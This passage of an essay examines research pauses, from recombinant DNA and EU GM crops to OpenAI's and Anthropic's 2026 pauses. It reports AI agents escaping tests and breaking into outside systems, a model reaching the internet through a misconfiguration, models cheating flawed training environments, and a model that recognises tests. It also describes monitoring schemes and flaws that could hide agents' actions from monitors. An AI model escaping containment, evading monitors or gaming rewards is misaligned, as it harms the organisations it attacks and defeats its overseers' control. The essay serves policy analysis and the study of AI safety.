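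Park and colleagues (2011) estimated that farmers in Europe were missing out on between €443 million and €929 million a year across all GM crops that could have been useful there. Kovak and colleagues (2022) calculated that if Europe had adopted GM crops as widely as the United States, greenhouse gas emissions would have been about 33 million tonnes a year lower, equivalent to 7.5% of European farming emissions. Both estimates describe Europe long after 2004, so they mostly measure the harm from what followed the moratorium.

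Approvals resumed after the moratorium, but planting did not. Europe imports large amounts of GM animal feed, yet the only GM crop its farmers have grown for long is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, before the moratorium. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and found GM crops no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones. Five years later the EU let governments forbid planting without giving a scientific reason, and more than half of them did. The official condition for ending the moratorium concerned labels, but labels could not satisfy the many voters who had never wanted these crops at all. This is the closest real example of Bostrom's worry that a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

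### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI responded immediately by stopping its most capable models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model that has already learned from large amounts of text practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company described these measures on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical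 capabilities* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

By OpenAI's account, it used the two weeks to attack its own research environments, repair the weaknesses and extend its monitoring. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools, whereas before it monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful AI systems to investigate. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the staff on duty, who must stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. This protection continues after the pause, and the computing power devoted to it is some evidence that OpenAI takes it seriously.

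The condition for ending the pause was weaker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, decided when it had met them and published no thresholds for meeting them. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed the pause and said companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable standards rather than wait for a fixed period. Axios adds that nothing guarantees companies will do so. Several people who might have insisted on it, including the head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI.

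The company did publish some results from a test built from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models an opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break in during 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is less reassuring because testers have found that it can recognise a test about half the time, so it may behave differently outside tests.

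OpenAI says several long-running projects also contributed to Astra's behaviour, so the pause doesn't deserve all the credit. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had separately slowed work on Astra because of the model's own hacking ability, possibly the first time a leading AI company had held back one of its models for that reason.

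In a second incident, in September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training, testing and internal use of its most capable models, a much broader pause than the previous one. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause around September 20, about three weeks after the large run restarted. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2. If that is right, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing, but the date may be a misprint for September 20.

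The September incident is the best evidence about what the August pause achieved. One aim of the pause was to stop any single failure from opening a route to the internet, but a research model then got online through a misconfiguration. OpenAI says it contained the incident, so the extra monitoring may have helped, but two weeks was clearly not enough to find all the weaknesses.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let the agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems, communicate with one another when they weren't supposed to, and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access during training of its frontier models. It also says the agents found no trivially easy way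 to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

This is a good example of learning by waiting, because OpenAI could find these serious weaknesses with the models it already had. But they had survived the previous round of repairs, and nobody knows how many others survived this one.

Outsiders could confirm some of the work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and that Brotli's developers have since released fixed versions and a public record of the flaw. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations can check their own systems.

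The more important claims are harder to verify. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. By then training had been running again for three weeks, and the evaluators had had no say in when it restarted.

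OpenAI says it lost some ground during its September pause, and its rivals did not pause with it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, about two days into the pause, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic had finished most of the work on that model beforehand, so the release doesn't show that it took advantage of the pause. The pause also lasted only 11 days. If capability doubles every four months, a company that makes no progress in that time falls behind by about 6%. OpenAI was set back again at the end of September, when it halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

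### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's first pause of the year began in April, before any of the summer's incidents. Its models practise in thousands of *training environments*, simulated tasks that score their work. If an environment has a flaw, a model can learn to get the score by cheating. By the spring, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them. This is the argument from speed applied to a single company. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

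During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. It put each one back only after it was fixed and passed a new review. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave each team exit criteria to meet before returning to normal work. Most teams had met them by early summer. These are better exit conditions than a date, although Anthropic has not published the criteria.

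The freeze did not prevent the incidents disclosed that summer. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its own tests. Anthropic admits that its spring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, which is where the incidents it disclosed in July had happened. A pause gives a company time to fix the problems it knows about, but the company can easily overlook an important one.

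After the incidents, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person, and it adapted the classifier for training so that models would not learn to evade it. It asked outside testers to seal their environments, tell the model what is off limits and check that each task can be solved. By August 31 most training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

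Anthropic also learned about a possible cause by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that had let models cheat or could have done so. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The result, which researchers obtained without building a more capable model, suggests that flawed training can produce the behaviour seen in the summer. It doesn't show that such flaws were the main or only cause of the real incidents.

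A later assessment by Anthropic is less encouraging. The company's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it says that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour in advance is still difficult. Anthropic could restart its training with better containment and monitoring, but it still had no test that would show whether the next model was safe.

The current delay differs in that no incident prompted it. In November Anthropic postponed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wants more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, as part of this work, Anthropic has set up restricted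 computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and now assesses whether a major new algorithm is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A conditional extension is better than a fixed end date, but outsiders can't check the standard or the schedule. In the comments on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic has just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody inside the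 company would probably expose a fake pause.

There is some independent reason to believe Anthropic did postpone something. Tech Trenches, a blog otherwise scathing about the announcement, notes that the company told investors in an October 26 filing about a delay of "more than a month", and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. This supports the claim that the schedule changed, but not the claim that the extra time is making the next model safer.

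The delay may not be long enough. On Gan's assumptions, a company that put all its computing power into safety research for six weeks would remove a little over a quarter of the later hazard. Anthropic is doing much less, since it is still serving customers and continuing smaller research projects.

Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is hard to interpret. Customers lost little, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, which republishes other outlets' stories.

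### Who decided when to restart

The length of these pauses seems to have depended more on who could end them than on how dangerous the work was. At Asilomar, the scientists who wanted to do the experiments agreed on the terms for resuming them, and the pause lasted seven months. AI companies that decided for themselves when to restart training did so within days or weeks. American health officials, who had no experiments of their own to resume, took more than three years to end their pause. In Europe, governments hostile to GM crops held a veto, and new planting has barely begun after more than twenty-five years.

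If that pattern is real, who decides when to end a pause matters as much as the exit condition, because researchers and companies have reasons to restart too early, while officials and opponents have reasons to restart too late. But four cases can't establish a pattern, and these four differ in many other ways. A seven-month pause on a few experiments was also easier to end than a dispute about what millions of people eat.

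The cases are also unrepresentative. People stopped because they already took the danger seriously and were able to stop, so their experience may not apply to a developer who had to be forced. Google and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their models, too, had broken into outside companies during tests, and a fair comparison would include what followed at Google and Meta as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cases where nobody proposed a pause, or where people discussed one and rejected it, are easily forgotten, even though they would show what happens when work continues.

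EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) contrasts Asilomar with AI, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It adds that a slowdown might suit AI companies by letting them recover their costs or excusing a plateau in their models' performance. The pauses of 2026 count against the strongest version of this argument, because two companies stopped work they valued. A plateau also fits badly with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But suspicion about the companies' motives is a good reason to want pauses that outsiders can verify.

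Nobody knows what would have happened without the pauses, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. OpenAI's August pause was followed by another escape, but without the pause that escape might have come sooner or done more damage. Recombinant DNA research might have been just as safe without the letter or the meeting. Measuring how much pauses help would require many similar pauses, with good records of accidents before and after each one, and no long pause has ever bound every leading developer of a technology.

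| Pause | What prompted it | Use of the time | Exit condition | Who stopped | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | Fear that altered bacteria would spread disease | Designing containment | Hazards better understood or containment available | All laboratories, as far as anyone knows | Work resumed under guidelines, which the NIH later relaxed |
| Gain-of-function research, October 2014 to December 2017 | Accidents in US government laboratories | Reviewing risks and writing policy | A new funding policy | Projects with US funding, with ten exceptions | Reviews before funding, then a new suspension in May 2025 |
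| GM crops in the EU, October 1998 to May 2004 | Public distrust and fears for the environment | Writing laws | Labelling and tracing rules | Applicants for new approvals in the EU | Imports resumed, but hardly any new planting |
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | The company's own requirements | OpenAI, for some training | Lasting monitoring, but another escape in September |
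| OpenAI, about September 20 to October 1, 2026 | A model reached the internet | Finding and repairing escape routes | Repairs and better controls, as judged by OpenAI | OpenAI, for its most capable models | No internet access in frontier training; evaluators had not verified the fixes they were told about |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Training environments arriving faster than checks | Rebuilding and reviewing them | Each repaired environment passes review | Anthropic, for changes to environments | Over 10% flagged, but outside tests overlooked |
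| Anthropic, several weeks in summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Detecting and blocking escapes | New classifier or review by a person | Anthropic, for riskier environments and some tests | Most training resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Security and alignment | Anthropic is satisfied | Anthropic, for one large pretraining run | Not yet known |
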